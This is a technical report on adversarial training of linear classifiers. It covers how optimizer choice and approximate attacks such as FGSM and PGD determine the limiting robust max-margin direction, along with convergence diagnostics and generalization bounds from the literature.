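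The experiments used random Gaussian data with 100 features and between about 3 and 100 examples, with 10,000 training steps and three random seeds. For each attack norm, the classifier trained with the matching optimizer withstood the largest perturbations, and the differences between optimizers grew with the ratio of features to examples. Coordinate descent ended slightly short of the margin that an exact solver found, because it converges more slowly than gradient descent. Adding a very small ℓ_p penalty to the clean loss leads to the same classifiers.

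Adversarial training can find the most robust classifier without knowing or searching for the largest admissible radius. Faghri and colleagues also criticize it for requiring this, which is too strong as a general claim. On the two-point dataset, gradient descent reaches u_∞ at any radius from 1/4 up to 1/2, and with an optimizer matched to the attack, any radius below γ_q works. The need to search comes largely from using gradient descent against an attack it doesn't match.

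With a matched optimizer and a common radius on separable data, the attack can still change the speed. Write g for the gap γ_q − ε. The duality argument bounds the shortfall in the ℓ_q margin by ln n/‖w_t‖_p, and the norm satisfies

‖w_t‖_p ≥ ln((1 + g²t)/n) / g.

For ten examples, γ_q = 1 and t = 10^6, the shortfall is at most 0.20 for clean training and at most 0.033 at ε = 0.9. If we choose the radius for the length of the run, so that g is about √(en/t), the bound falls like 1/√t. The speed-up that Li and colleagues found for ℓ2 attacks thus extends to every matched pair in continuous time, including coordinate descent with ℓ∞ attacks. As in the ℓ2 case, choosing this radius requires knowing γ_q quite accurately. Tsilivis and colleagues estimated γ_∞ by running clean coordinate descent for 10^5 steps, which already gives an approximation of u_∞.

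Larger steps speed up clean training too. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proves that clean steepest descent with steps inversely proportional to the loss closes the margin gap at a rate of ln n/T. The proof requires a strongly convex norm, which excludes ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The paper proves the same rate for adversarial training by normalized gradient descent when q is above 1 and at most 2, but this training still converges to u_{2,q}(ε). With constant steps, slow convergence also occurs in non-linear models. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) proves that clean gradient descent on a non-linear network approaches the best robustness margin at a rate of only 1/ln t.

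For this narrow problem, adversarial training looks unnecessary if a matched optimizer is practical, but often it isn't. Coordinate descent changes one weight per step, which is a poor way to train a large model, and adversarial training lets gradient descent get closer to u_∞ without it. When the examples have different radii, as in the work of Salehi and Hassibi, the attack no longer subtracts the same constant from every classifier's margin. It can then change the limit even if the norms match, an effect no choice of optimizer can replace. The equivalence also fails above γ_q, because the robust loss has a finite minimizer there.

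### Sign descent, Adam and Muon

Most large models are now trained with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so its steps often resemble sign descent steps. Papers on Adam call the margin it favors the "ℓ∞ margin" or "max-norm margin", meaning the lowest score divided by ‖w‖_∞. In this report's terminology, that is the ℓ1 margin, which protects against ℓ1 attacks.

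Even on clean data, Adam's limit depends on details:

- A small constant in the denominator of Adam's update keeps it from dividing by zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* shows that a small positive constant τ makes the classifier first nearly maximize the ℓ1 margin and only much later approach the largest ℓ2 margin. With step sizes falling like 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps of order (ln(1/τ))². Reaching a fixed ℓ2 margin above that of every classifier with the largest ℓ1 margin takes a power of 1/τ, and PyTorch's default τ is 10^(−8).
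- Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, set that constant to zero and study steps proportional to t^α in continuous time. For a linear model whose direction converges, decaying steps lead to the ℓ1 margin. Constant steps do so too if the gradient's direction converges and none of its entries vanishes in the limit. When α exceeds 1/2, the limit depends on the starting point and no fixed margin describes it.
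- Batching matters as well. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, construct datasets on which Adam converges to u_2 when it processes one example at a time. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, keeps the same preference however one batches the data.

Muon replaces the averaged gradient of a weight matrix with a nearly orthogonal matrix, which makes it approximately steepest descent in the spectral norm, the largest singular value. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) studies which linear classifier Muon converges to when there are several classes and the weights form a matrix. With two classes and a single weight vector, the vector's only singular value is its ℓ2 length, so the idealized step is a normalized gradient step. Muon should then have the same bias toward u_2 as gradient descent.

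All four papers analyze clean training. The closest result for attacked data is Theorem 4.3 with r = ∞, which covers sign descent with infinitesimal steps but not Adam's momentum or running averages. If Adam behaves like sign descent, it is a poor match for ℓ∞ attacks, and on the two-point dataset at ε = 0.1 it would converge to (1, 1), the least robust classifier in the table. Nobody seems to have proved this for Adam.

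Experiments on deep networks weakly support matching the optimizer to the attack norm. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers against several attacks. When they trained their smallest convolutional network against ℓ∞ attacks, AdamW (Adam with weight decay) gave lower ℓ∞ robustness than stochastic gradient descent or Muon. The support is weak because the networks are non-linear, and the paper's theory bounds the size of Muon's updates without identifying a limiting classifier.

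## Using an approximate attack: how the limit changes

The limits described so far assume that training finds the exact worst perturbation at every step. This is infeasible for a neural network, so practitioners approximate the perturbation with a few gradient steps on the input. On a linear classifier, some of these approximations still find the exact worst perturbation, while others make training converge to a different direction.

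The gradient of an example's loss with respect to its input is ℓ'(y w·x) y w. Because ℓ' is negative, the gradient points along −yw at every input, and only its length varies. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves each coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On a linear classifier, this is exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation. A single step of length ε along the gradient, normalized to unit ℓ2 length, is likewise the worst ℓ2 perturbation. Neither step is exact for ℓ1 attacks, where the worst perturbation changes only the feature with the largest weight. Feng and Paudice prove their convergence theorem for the exact ℓ∞ attack, so it also applies to a linear classifier trained with FGSM.

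The usual multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes K steps of size a. If a step takes the example outside the allowed ball, PGD moves it back to the nearest point in the ball. The steps usually follow the sign of the gradient for ℓ∞ attacks and the normalized gradient for ℓ2 attacks.

### Attacks that stop short

Suppose PGD starts at the clean example and takes K sign steps of size a. Each coordinate moves in the same direction at every step, so the total displacement is −y sign(w) times the smaller of Ka and ε. If Ka is at least ε, the attack is exact. If Ka is smaller, the attack is exact for radius Ka instead, so training converges to u_{2,∞}(Ka), which does not depend on ε.

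On the two-point dataset, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), the exact attack at ε = 0.25 leads to (1, 0), but two sign steps of 0.05 lead to (0.4, 0.15), the limit for radius 0.1. At ε = 0.6, which exceeds this dataset's γ_∞ of 0.5, an exact attack would drive the weights to zero, but the same two steps still lead to (0.4, 0.15). Fitting every attacked example in a run is therefore not evidence that any classifier withstands the stated radius.

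An ℓ2 attack that stops short of its budget changes only the speed of training, because the limit is u_2 at every radius below γ_2. In the earlier example with γ_2 = 1 and a budget of 0.9, taking only five normalized steps of 0.1 cuts the length of the weights after 10,000 training steps from 24.0 to 11.1.

The path-length proof extends this to any attack that returns the worst point of some fixed convex set around each example. For example, image attacks usually keep pixel values between 0 and 1, which cuts off part of the ball around an image with very dark or bright pixels. A sign step followed by this clipping finds the worst point of the truncated ball, and training converges to the ℓ2 max-margin classifier of the truncated balls.

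### Steps in the wrong norm

An ℓ2-normalized step of length ε stays inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, so it is a valid ℓ∞ attack, but a weak one, because it lowers the score by ε‖w‖_2 instead of ε‖w‖_1. It is the exact attack for the ℓ2 ball of radius ε, so if ε is below γ_2, training converges to u_2, as it would with no attack.

Taking more of these steps helps, because clipping each coordinate at ε lets the small weights catch up with the large ones. With enough steps every coordinate with a nonzero weight reaches ε. Before that, the coordinates with large weights get the full perturbation and the others get less. Ten normalized steps of length 0.1 on the two-point dataset, clipped at 0.25, move the first coordinate by 0.25 and the second by w_2/‖w‖_2, as long as that is below 0.25. The first point always has the lower score, so the limiting direction must be parallel to that point after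 the attack:

w_2/w_1 = (0.25 − w_2/‖w‖_2) / 0.25.

The solution is w_2/w_1 = 0.203. Training converges to this ratio because a larger w_2 strengthens the attack on the second feature, which moves the direction back.

| Attack under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 | Limit, up to scale | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|
| One sign step of 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Ten ℓ2-normalized steps of 0.1, clipped | (1, 0.203) | 0.458 |
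| Two sign steps of 0.05 | (0.4, 0.15) | 0.432 |
| One ℓ2-normalized step of 0.25 | (2, 1) | 0.417 |

The opposite mistake is to use sign steps under an ℓ2 budget. In d dimensions, a sign step of size ε/√d has ℓ2 length ε, so training converges to u_{2,∞}(ε/√d) rather than u_2. With ε = 0.25 on the two-point dataset, the limit is (0.323, 0.073), whose ℓ2 margin is 0.543, compared with 0.559 for u_2. Taking more steps doesn't help, because projecting onto the ℓ2 ball shortens the perturbation without turning it towards w.

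### Steps that shrink with the loss

An attack that follows the raw gradient, without taking its sign or normalizing it, weakens as training succeeds. For the exponential loss, one raw step of size α moves an example with score s by αe^(−s)‖w‖_2, and the exponential shrinks much faster than the weights grow. With α = 1 and weights along (2, 1), the first point of the two-point dataset moves by 0.06 at a score of 5, by 0.0008 at a score of 10, and by less than one ten-millionth at a score of 20.

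No published theorem seems to cover this case, but one can work out the limit. Suppose the attack stays within an ℓ_q radius below γ_q, so that training can still raise every score. Late in training, e^(−s) is of order 1/t for the examples that matter, and ‖w‖_2 is of order ln t. The perturbation adds about (ln t)/t² to the weights at step t. These contributions have a finite sum while the weights grow without bound, so the direction of the weights converges to u_2, as in clean training. Under an ℓ2 threat, adversarial training loses only its speed-up, but under an ℓ∞ threat it loses the change of direction it was meant to produce.

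Taking more raw steps delays the problem. Each step lowers the score, which makes the next gradient larger. A continuous approximation gives about e^s/(α‖w‖_2²) steps before the score falls substantially. In the example with α = 1, that is about 70 steps at a score of 10 and 380,000 at a score of 20. Since e^s grows in proportion to t, training ten times as long would require nearly ten times as many attack steps.

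Sign steps can fail for a related reason, which *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes for classifiers in general. If a classifier gets a point right, multiplying its outputs by a growing constant drives the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss, for two classes) toward zero. At finite precision the gradient becomes exactly zero, and PGD gets stuck. Training a linear classifier on separable data scales up its outputs in the same way.

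In single precision, the predicted probability of the positive class rounds to 1 at a score of about 17. Code that subtracts the target, also 1, then gets a gradient of zero, so an attack that follows the gradient's sign doesn't move the point. With weights (34, 0), both points of the two-point dataset have clean scores of 17. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.25 should lower these scores to 8.5, where the loss is still large enough to update the weights. Instead, the points stay where they are, and their contribution to the weight update also rounds to zero. The remedy in the 2019 paper is to use gradients of differences between the model's outputs, before the loss. For a linear classifier, this amounts to using w itself.

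### Random starts

PGD often starts from a random point in the ball rather than from the clean example. Suppose an ℓ∞ attack starts from a uniformly random point in the ball and takes K sign steps of size a, for a total length of A = Ka. Each coordinate starts at most 2ε from its worst-case position, so A = 2ε is enough to make the attack exact from any start.

With a shorter total, a coordinate reaches its worst position only if it starts within A of it, which has probability A/(2ε). Otherwise it stops short by a random amount. One full-length sign step from a random start is therefore weaker on a linear classifier than the same step from the clean example. It moves a coordinate towards the boundary by 0.75ε on average, instead of ε. For a general total up to 2ε, the average is

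A − A²/(4ε).

This average is roughly the effective radius early in training, but not in the limit. The draws that lower the score most contribute most of the exponential loss, and their share increases as the weights grow. Averaged over all draws, an example's loss is at most its exact worst-case loss and at least (A/(2ε))^d times that, where d is the number of features. This factor doesn't depend on the weights, so it changes the scores by only a constant.

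That is enough to adapt the path-length argument. Every attacked example still lies in the ball, so the average update keeps its component along u_{2,∞}(ε). For infinitesimal steps on the loss averaged over draws, the lowest score under the full attack is at least

γ_{2,∞}(ε)‖w‖_2 − C − ln n − d ln(2ε/A).

Dividing by ‖w‖_2 removes the constants in the limit, so the direction converges to u_{2,∞}(ε), as with an exact attack. (Even uniform noise with no attack steps would lead there eventually. The shortfall then grows like the logarithm of the weights, which is still negligible compared with the weights.)

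In high dimension this limit is mostly of theoretical interest. With 784 features and A = ε, the last term is 543, and it becomes negligible only once the weights bring the loss far below e^(−543). At the weight sizes that a real run reaches, the effective radius of the attack on feature j is between A − A²/(4ε) and ε. It approaches ε only once |w_j| is large compared with both 1/ε and 1/A.

An approximate attack can slow convergence even in two dimensions. For the exact attack at ε = 0.25 on the two-point dataset, Feng and Paudice prove that the directional error shrinks like ln ln t / ln t. With random starts and A = ε, the approximate attack cancels all but about 4/w_2² of the first point's second feature. The second weight then grows like the cube root of the first, and the error shrinks only like (ln t)^(−2/3). In a continuous-time calculation, when the first weight reaches 40, the second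 is about 11, compared with about 9 under the exact attack.

These calculations average over all possible starts at each step. Actual training draws one start per example per step, and with 784 features and A = ε, the chance that every coordinate reaches its worst position is 2^(−784). The average loss can therefore depend on draws that never occur in a run, and how the weights behave then appears to be an open question. Training is easier to analyze if each example's start is drawn once and reused throughout. The attack then finds the worst point of a fixed, smaller box around each example, and training converges to the max-margin classifier of those boxes.

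For ℓ2 attacks from a random start, no fixed number of steps finds the exact worst-case perturbation. Every step points along −yw, and the projection only gradually removes the component of the starting point perpendicular to w. Perpendicular displacements in opposite directions are equally likely, so they cancel on average. The remaining effect is the same for all unit weight vectors, so the limit for the averaged loss is still u_2.

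### Scale invariance

The main condition in the published theory also separates normalized steps from raw ones. It requires the perturbation to be scale invariant, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive constant leaves the perturbation unchanged. On a linear classifier, sign steps and normalized steps meet this condition because they depend only on the direction of w. A raw gradient step doesn't, because it vanishes as the weights grow.

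Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), study homogeneous networks, which include linear classifiers. They show that under continuous-time training with FGSM, its ℓ2 counterpart or PGD, the normalized parameters approach the direction of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point of a margin problem on the attacked examples. *Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks* (2023) states the condition explicitly and proves a version for networks whose weights are tensors. It checks that FGSM, the normalized ℓ2 step and both kinds of PGD are scale invariant. The limit is then a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point of

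minimize ½‖W‖_2² subject to y_i f(x_i + δ_i(W); W) ≥ 1 for every i,

where W stands for all the weights, f is the network's output and δ_i(W) is the perturbation that the attack finds, whether or not it is the worst one. The proof assumes that at some point in training the network fits all the attacked examples.

For a linear classifier and FGSM, this is again the robust support vector machine program, so the limit in the theorem is u_{2,∞}(ε). With short sign steps, the limit is u_{2,∞}(Ka).

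The theorem is less informative about attacks that are scale invariant but not exact for any fixed set. Its proof follows the full gradient of the attacked loss, which includes the effect of the weights on the perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training ignores that effect. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring it for exact attacks, but not in general. In the example with ten clipped ℓ2 steps, ordinary training converges to w_2/w_1 = 0.203, while differentiating through the attack would lead to w_2/w_1 = 0.112, the direction with the largest score margin on the attacked points.

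Lyu and Zhu also prove that deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices to produce a linear classifier, converge under adversarial training to the max-margin solution of the original dataset. This agrees with the results for a single weight vector under ℓ2 attacks. The deep-network result can't hold for every attack norm, because a linear classifier is a deep linear network with one layer, and ℓ∞ attacks change the solution it converges to.

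### A guarantee that includes the attack

Most convergence results take the perturbation as given. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) also bounds the number of steps the attack needs. It covers ℓ2 attacks on two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a constant between 0 and 1. If that constant is 1, the network is linear.

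Their attack uses raw gradient steps, but on a different loss. They point out that the logistic loss is an upper bound (up to scaling) on the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. An attacker who maximizes an upper bound may raise it without causing a mistake, so they replace the logistic loss with a lower bound, the reflected loss −ln(1 + e^z), where z is the score.

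On a linear classifier, reflection also keeps the gradient from vanishing on correctly classified examples. The slope of the ordinary logistic loss has size 1/(1 + e^z), which tends to zero as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct label. The slope of the reflected loss has size e^z/(1 + e^z), which tends to one. It vanishes only when the example is already badly misclassified, and by then the attack has succeeded. With sign steps or normalized steps, the two losses give identical perturbations on a linear classifier, apart from rounding. In experiments on networks, Mianjy and Arora found that reflection had no significant effect on test performance.

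Their theorem concerns new data. Suppose that every example the distribution can produce has length at most R and that one classifier has ℓ2 margin at least γ on all of them, with γ > ε. Each training step uses one fresh example. For a linear classifier, at most

128(R + ε)² / ((γ − ε)²δ²)

steps are enough to find weights with an expected robust error of at most 2δ. The robust error is the probability that some perturbation within the radius causes a mistake. For R = 1, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.25 and a robust error of 10%, the bound is 1.28 million steps.

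The attack also needs many steps. Its step size can be at most 1/‖W‖_2², and at that size it must take at least 8ε²‖W‖_2²/δ steps. With the same numbers and weights of length 10, this is 1,000 attack steps for each training step. The worst-case total is of order (γ − ε)^(−4)δ^(−5). For a linear classifier, one normalized step is enough, so this part of the result matters mainly for networks.

One lemma in the proof shows that training reaches a point where the average slope of the loss on the attacked examples is small. As in the earlier proofs, this follows because each update makes progress along the best classifier. The lemma holds for any attack that stays in the ball, however poor. An attack that leaves every example unchanged also stays in the ball, so success against the training attack alone is weak evidence of robustness, and the proof needs the attack's guarantee to bound the robust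 error. The theorem gives this bound for one set of weights found during the run, so it does not identify a limiting direction.

### Perturbations from earlier weights

Reusing perturbations instead of recomputing them at every step saves computation. If we compute them only once, the perturbed examples form a fixed dataset. If that dataset is separable, training converges to its ℓ2 max-margin classifier, by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues.

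An approximate attack can lead to a classifier with a much smaller margin than the exact attack would. For the single example (0.5, 0.25) with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, the perturbation computed at weights (2, 1) moves the example to (0.1, −0.15), and training converges to that direction. The resulting classifier puts a negative weight on a feature whose clean value is positive, and its ℓ∞ margin is 0.05. The exact attack would have led to (1, 0), with a margin of 0.5.

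Recomputing the perturbation only every ten steps or so should do little harm in the long run, because the updates shrink as the loss falls and the weights move less between attacks. But if the perturbation is recomputed only after the model has fully refitted, training may never converge. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, proves that the weights on weak features can then keep changing sign. There seems to be no theorem for the cases in between, or for attacks whose quality varies from example to example as training proceeds. If each example has its own fixed effective radius in ℓ2, the result of Salehi and Hassibi applies, and the limit is their robust max-margin classifier for those radii.

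## Judging a trained classifier: distance from the limit and accuracy on new data

A training run stops long before the classifier reaches its limit, and the training loss is a poor measure of the remaining distance. For a linear classifier, we can measure that distance because a convex program gives the limiting direction. We have to judge accuracy on new data separately, because even the exact limit has a guaranteed margin only on the training examples.

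### A checking procedure

For gradient descent, the check has three steps:

1. Solve the robust support vector machine program at the radius used in training. If it has no solution, the radius is at or above γ_q and there is no limiting direction. Otherwise the solution gives the direction u_{2,q}(ε) and its margin γ_{2,q}(ε), written u and γ below.
2. At steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, record the length ‖w‖_2, the directional error, and the robust margin, which is the lowest score under the exact attack divided by ‖w‖_2.
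3. Plot all three against ln t.

Feng and Paudice split the weights into a component v = w·u and a perpendicular part w_⊥, which makes the plots easier to interpret. For ℓ∞ attacks, the logistic loss summed over the examples, and any constant step size, they prove that

v ≥ ln(1 + ηγ²t/2) / γ,

while ‖w_⊥‖_2 grows no faster than ln ln t. The directional error is at most 2‖w_⊥‖_2/v. The length should therefore approach a straight line of slope 1/γ, and the robust margin should approach γ.

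The table shows adversarial training on the two-point dataset, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 1/4. The limit is (1, 0) and γ is 0.25. The figures are for the exponential loss, with the updates treated as a continuous path.

| Robust loss | Steps of size 1 | w_1 | w_2 | Directional error | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−3) | 1.6 × 10^4 | 25.5 | 6.9 | 0.26 | 0.241 |
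| 10^(−6) | 1.6 × 10^7 | 52.8 | 9.9 | 0.18 | 0.246 |
| 10^(−12) | 1.6 × 10^13 | 107.9 | 12.8 | 0.12 | 0.248 |

The loss falls by a factor of a billion while the directional error falls by about half. The limiting direction has a zero second component, but the second weight keeps growing during training, and the error shrinks only because the first weight grows faster. Most of the fall in the loss comes from the weight vector getting longer. Doubling the weights in the first row would lower the loss to 1.5 × 10^(−6) without changing the direction.

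The robust margin converges sooner than the direction, but it still limits the directional error. The lowest attacked score of any w is at most γ w·u, so a classifier with robust margin m has a directional error of at most

√(2(1 − m/γ)).

A margin within 1% of γ guarantees an error below 0.15, and a margin within 0.1% guarantees an error below 0.05.

If the program is too large to solve, the training run still gives bounds on γ. The robust margin is a lower bound. For the exponential loss, an upper bound is ‖∇R(w)‖_2/R(w), where R is the robust loss. This follows from the gradient inequality that Tsilivis and colleagues use in their convergence proof. In the first row of the table, these bounds place γ between 0.241 and 0.253. Using the upper bound in place of γ guarantees that the directional error is at most 0.30, and the true error is 0.26.

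### What can go wrong in the plots

An attack that doesn't use its full budget has a smaller effective radius, and training approaches the direction for that radius. If the attack on the two-point dataset takes only two sign steps of 0.05, the directional error, measured from (1, 0), levels off at 0.36 while the loss keeps falling. The slope of the length tends to 2.3 instead of 4. With an ℓ2 attack, the smaller radius changes the slope but not the direction that training approaches.

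A plateau in the directional error is hard to tell from slow convergence, since an error of 0.18 is normal after 16 million steps of exact training. The slope helps distinguish them because its inverse estimates the margin at the effective radius. One can find the radius with that margin, solve the program again at that radius, and check whether the error measured against the new direction keeps shrinking.

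If the radius exceeds γ_q, the length levels off and at least one attacked score stays at or below zero. That example alone keeps the average exponential loss at or above 1/n, so a lower loss under the exact attack proves that some classifier withstands the radius. A high loss is inconclusive. Feng and Paudice prove that for any ℓ∞ radius and any number of steps T, there is a dataset on which some classifier withstands the radius but the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on the radius. When the loss stays high, solving the program can determine whether the radius is too large.

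A jagged loss curve doesn't mean training has failed either. In clean training with a large constant step size, the loss may go up and down at first but eventually falls at every step. Feng and Paudice show that under ℓ∞ attacks it can rise infinitely often. In the earlier example of (0.5, 0.25) with radius 0.4, the direction converges even though the second weight keeps crossing zero and each full cycle late in training includes at least one step that raises the loss, whatever the step size.

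### Gradient descent and coordinate descent on new data

Tsilivis and colleagues bound the robust error on new data, meaning the chance that some allowed perturbation causes a mistake, for the classifiers that coordinate descent and gradient descent approach under attack. They assume that some weight vector w* classifies every possible example correctly under attack. (The proof also needs w* to give every attacked example a score of at least 1.) For an ℓ∞ attack and n training examples, the main terms are, up to constants,

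coordinate descent: (‖x‖_∞ √(ln d) + ε) ‖w*‖_1 / √n,
gradient descent: (‖x‖_2 + ε√d) ‖w*‖_2 / √n,

where ‖x‖ stands for the largest norm of a training example.

Which bound is smaller depends on how many entries of w* and x are nonzero. In the table below, "dense" means that all d entries are of order 1, and "sparse" means that only k of them are nonzero. The table lists both bounds multiplied by √n.

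| w* | Inputs | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(ln d) + εd | d + εd |
| Sparse | Dense | k√(ln d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| Dense | Sparse | d√(ln d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| Sparse | Sparse | k√(ln d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

When w* and the inputs are both sparse, coordinate descent and gradient descent have similar bounds without an attack. With k = 4 and d = 512, the attack adds 4ε to the coordinate descent bound and 45ε to the gradient descent bound. When w* is dense and the inputs are sparse, gradient descent has the better bound even under attack, so the optimizer that matches the attack norm is not always the better choice for new data.

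Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions with 512 features, between 64 and 1,024 training examples, and 262,144 test examples. A fixed weight vector, w*, labelled the inputs. When both w* and the inputs were dense, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalized about equally well without perturbations. With ℓ∞ perturbations in training and testing, gradient descent did worse than coordinate descent, although the bounds had predicted similar performance. The gap exceeded 20 percentage points when there were few training examples. When w* had about four nonzero entries and the inputs were dense, coordinate descent was better even without perturbations, and perturbations widened its lead.

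*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that helps explain the result for dense data. It splits the robust error into the error on clean data and a "boundary error", the share of examples that the classifier gets right before the attack but wrong after it. For Gaussian inputs in high dimension, the clean error depends only on the angle between w and w*. The boundary error also depends on ‖w‖_p/‖w‖_2, which measures how far the attack can lower a normalized score. Two classifiers at the same angle from w* therefore have the same clean error, but the one with the smaller ratio does better under attack.

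With 64 examples, u_∞ has at most 64 nonzero weights, so its ratio ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2 is at most 8. The weights of u_2 are spread over all 512 features, and if they are roughly Gaussian, the ratio is about 18. In that case, an ℓ∞ attack does more than twice as much damage to u_2 as to u_∞. Vilucchio and colleagues find that when data are scarce, choosing the right norm to regularize matters more as the perturbations grow.

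The 20-point gap is not purely an effect of adversarial training, because the clean classifiers were tested on clean data and the adversarial ones on attacked data. Coordinate descent has the same limit, u_∞, under clean and adversarial training, and u_2 would probably also have done badly under attack. The runs stopped at a training loss of 10^(−3) or after 200,000 iterations, so the classifiers being compared had not reached their limits. The simulations with dense inputs also don't satisfy the assumption behind the bounds, because Gaussian inputs can fall arbitrarily close to the boundary of w*.

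The gap disappears as ε approaches γ_∞, the largest admissible radius, because almost no choice of classifier remains. For Gaussian inputs, u_∞ is unique with probability 1, so the limits of both methods approach it and their test errors converge. In the simulations, the advantage of coordinate descent grew as the radius rose from zero to a quarter of γ_∞. Tsilivis and colleagues expect this advantage to vanish beyond some larger radius.

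A more robust classifier can be less accurate on clean data. On the dense data, with training at half of γ_∞, coordinate descent was more robust, but gradient descent had lower clean test error.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) gives a setting in which the robust max-margin classifier does worse than the clean max-margin classifier on attacked test data. The first feature is ya for a fixed a > 0, so it determines the label, and the other d − 1 features are independent Gaussian noise, here with unit variance. The attack can change only the first feature, and by less than a, so a classifier that uses only this feature is never wrong, even under attack.

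The training set has fewer than d − 1 examples, so the noise features can separate it by chance. Let h be the largest ℓ2 margin they achieve without the first feature, and let θ be the unit vector that achieves it. If the first weight is c and the noise weights are √(1 − c²)θ, the margin after an attack of radius ε is

c(a − ε) + √(1 − c²) h.

The maximum is at weights proportional to (a − ε, hθ). A larger training radius makes the informative feature less useful in training but leaves the noise as useful as before, so the classifier relies more on noise. On new data the noise is no help. Under a test attack of radius ε', the robust error is

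Φ(−(a − ε)(a − ε')/h),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This error rises with the training radius ε at every test radius below a, including zero.

In high dimension h is roughly √((d − 1)/n). Using this approximation, with a = 6 and a test radius of 4.5, the formula gives these errors:

| Features, examples | Training radius | Clean error | Predictions the attack changes | Robust error |
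|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 50 | 0 | near 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1,000, 50 | 4.5 | 2% | 31% | 31% |
| 10,000, 20 | 0 | 5% | 34% | 34% |
| 10,000, 20 | 4.5 | 34% | 22% | 46% |

According to Clarysse and colleagues, the effect occurs because adversarial training raises the clean error by more than it reduces the share of predictions the attack can change. The last two rows fit this explanation, but in the first two, the attack changes far more predictions after adversarial training because the classifier's scores on new data have moved much closer to zero.

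In five simulated runs with 1,000 features, 50 examples and a = 6, the robust error rose with the training radius and stayed close to the proven lower bound. With 10,000 features, the gap between adversarial and clean training first grew as the number of examples fell, then shrank because clean training also began to fail.

The result depends on the attack and on the shortage of data. Clarysse and colleagues extend it to ℓ1 attacks of radius below a, which put the whole perturbation on the feature with the largest weight. They overlook ties for the largest weight. With 1,000 features and 50 examples, the informative feature should keep the largest weight up to a radius of about 5.5. An ℓ2 attack of radius below γ_2 can't cause the effect, because the limit stays at u_2.

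Once n is well above 2(d − 1), the noise features almost never separate the training set by themselves. The limit is then exactly (1, 0, …, 0) at every training radius below a, so in this model adversarial training can harm the limit but never improve it. On real data, however, adversarial training can help. When Clarysse and colleagues covered parts of small photographs with 2 × 2 black masks, adversarial training of a neural network gave a lower robust error than clean training when the training set was large, but a higher one when it was small.

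### Fitting wrong labels without much harm

In high dimension, a linear classifier can often fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still predict well. This is called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2023) proves that it can also happen under adversarial training. The inputs are x = yμ + ξ, where μ is a fixed vector and ξ has independent, light-tailed entries with mean zero. At most a fraction η of the labels are wrong. The proof requires the dimension to be at least of order n‖μ‖_2² and n² ln n, and the radius to be below γ_q.

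For an attack norm above ℓ2, they bound the limit's robust error by

η + exp(−C[(‖μ‖_2² − 4ε‖μ‖_p)/((C' + ε)√d) − εd^(1/p − 1/2)]²),

where C and C' are constants. For attack norms up to ℓ2, the last term in the bracket is just ε. If n is fixed and ‖μ‖_2 grows faster than d^(1/4) but no faster than √d, the bound approaches η. For attack norms above ℓ2 the radius must also be small, and their sufficient condition is that ε is of order ‖μ‖_2/d^(1/p). The theorem covers every finite q, so ℓ∞ attacks appear only in the experiments.

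The overfitting is harmless because the examples are nearly perpendicular to each other in such high dimension. Training can fit each wrong label using the noise in that one example, and doing so has little effect on the score of a new input. The correctly labelled examples all push the weights towards μ, and they outnumber the mislabelled ones.

At a finite step t, the published bound has an extra term of order ‖μ‖_2 ln n/ln t to allow for the slow convergence of the direction. This term seems unnecessary, because Chen and colleagues bound the length of the weights at every step and their other lemmas give a matching lower bound on progress towards μ. The ratio of these two bounds gives the result without requiring the direction to have converged, so test accuracy can be near its best while the directional error is still large.

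Chen and colleagues' simulations fit this reading, since each run took only 1,000 steps of size 0.001. With 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels, the robust error fell towards 10% as the dimension d grew when ‖μ‖_2 was d^0.3 or d^0.4, but eventually rose when ‖μ‖_2 was d^0.2. The training error was zero throughout. They did not compare these classifiers with clean training under the same attack, so the result shows that adversarial training can work well here but not that it is needed.

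This result is compatible with that of Clarysse and colleagues. For their model with a = 6 and an ℓ1 attack, ‖μ‖_2² − 4ε‖μ‖_p is positive only for radii below 1.5, though the comparison is rough because their first feature has no noise. With 1,000 features and 50 examples, training and testing at radius 1.5 gives a robust error of about three in a million. Adversarial training is still worse than clean training at that radius, but both errors are negligible.

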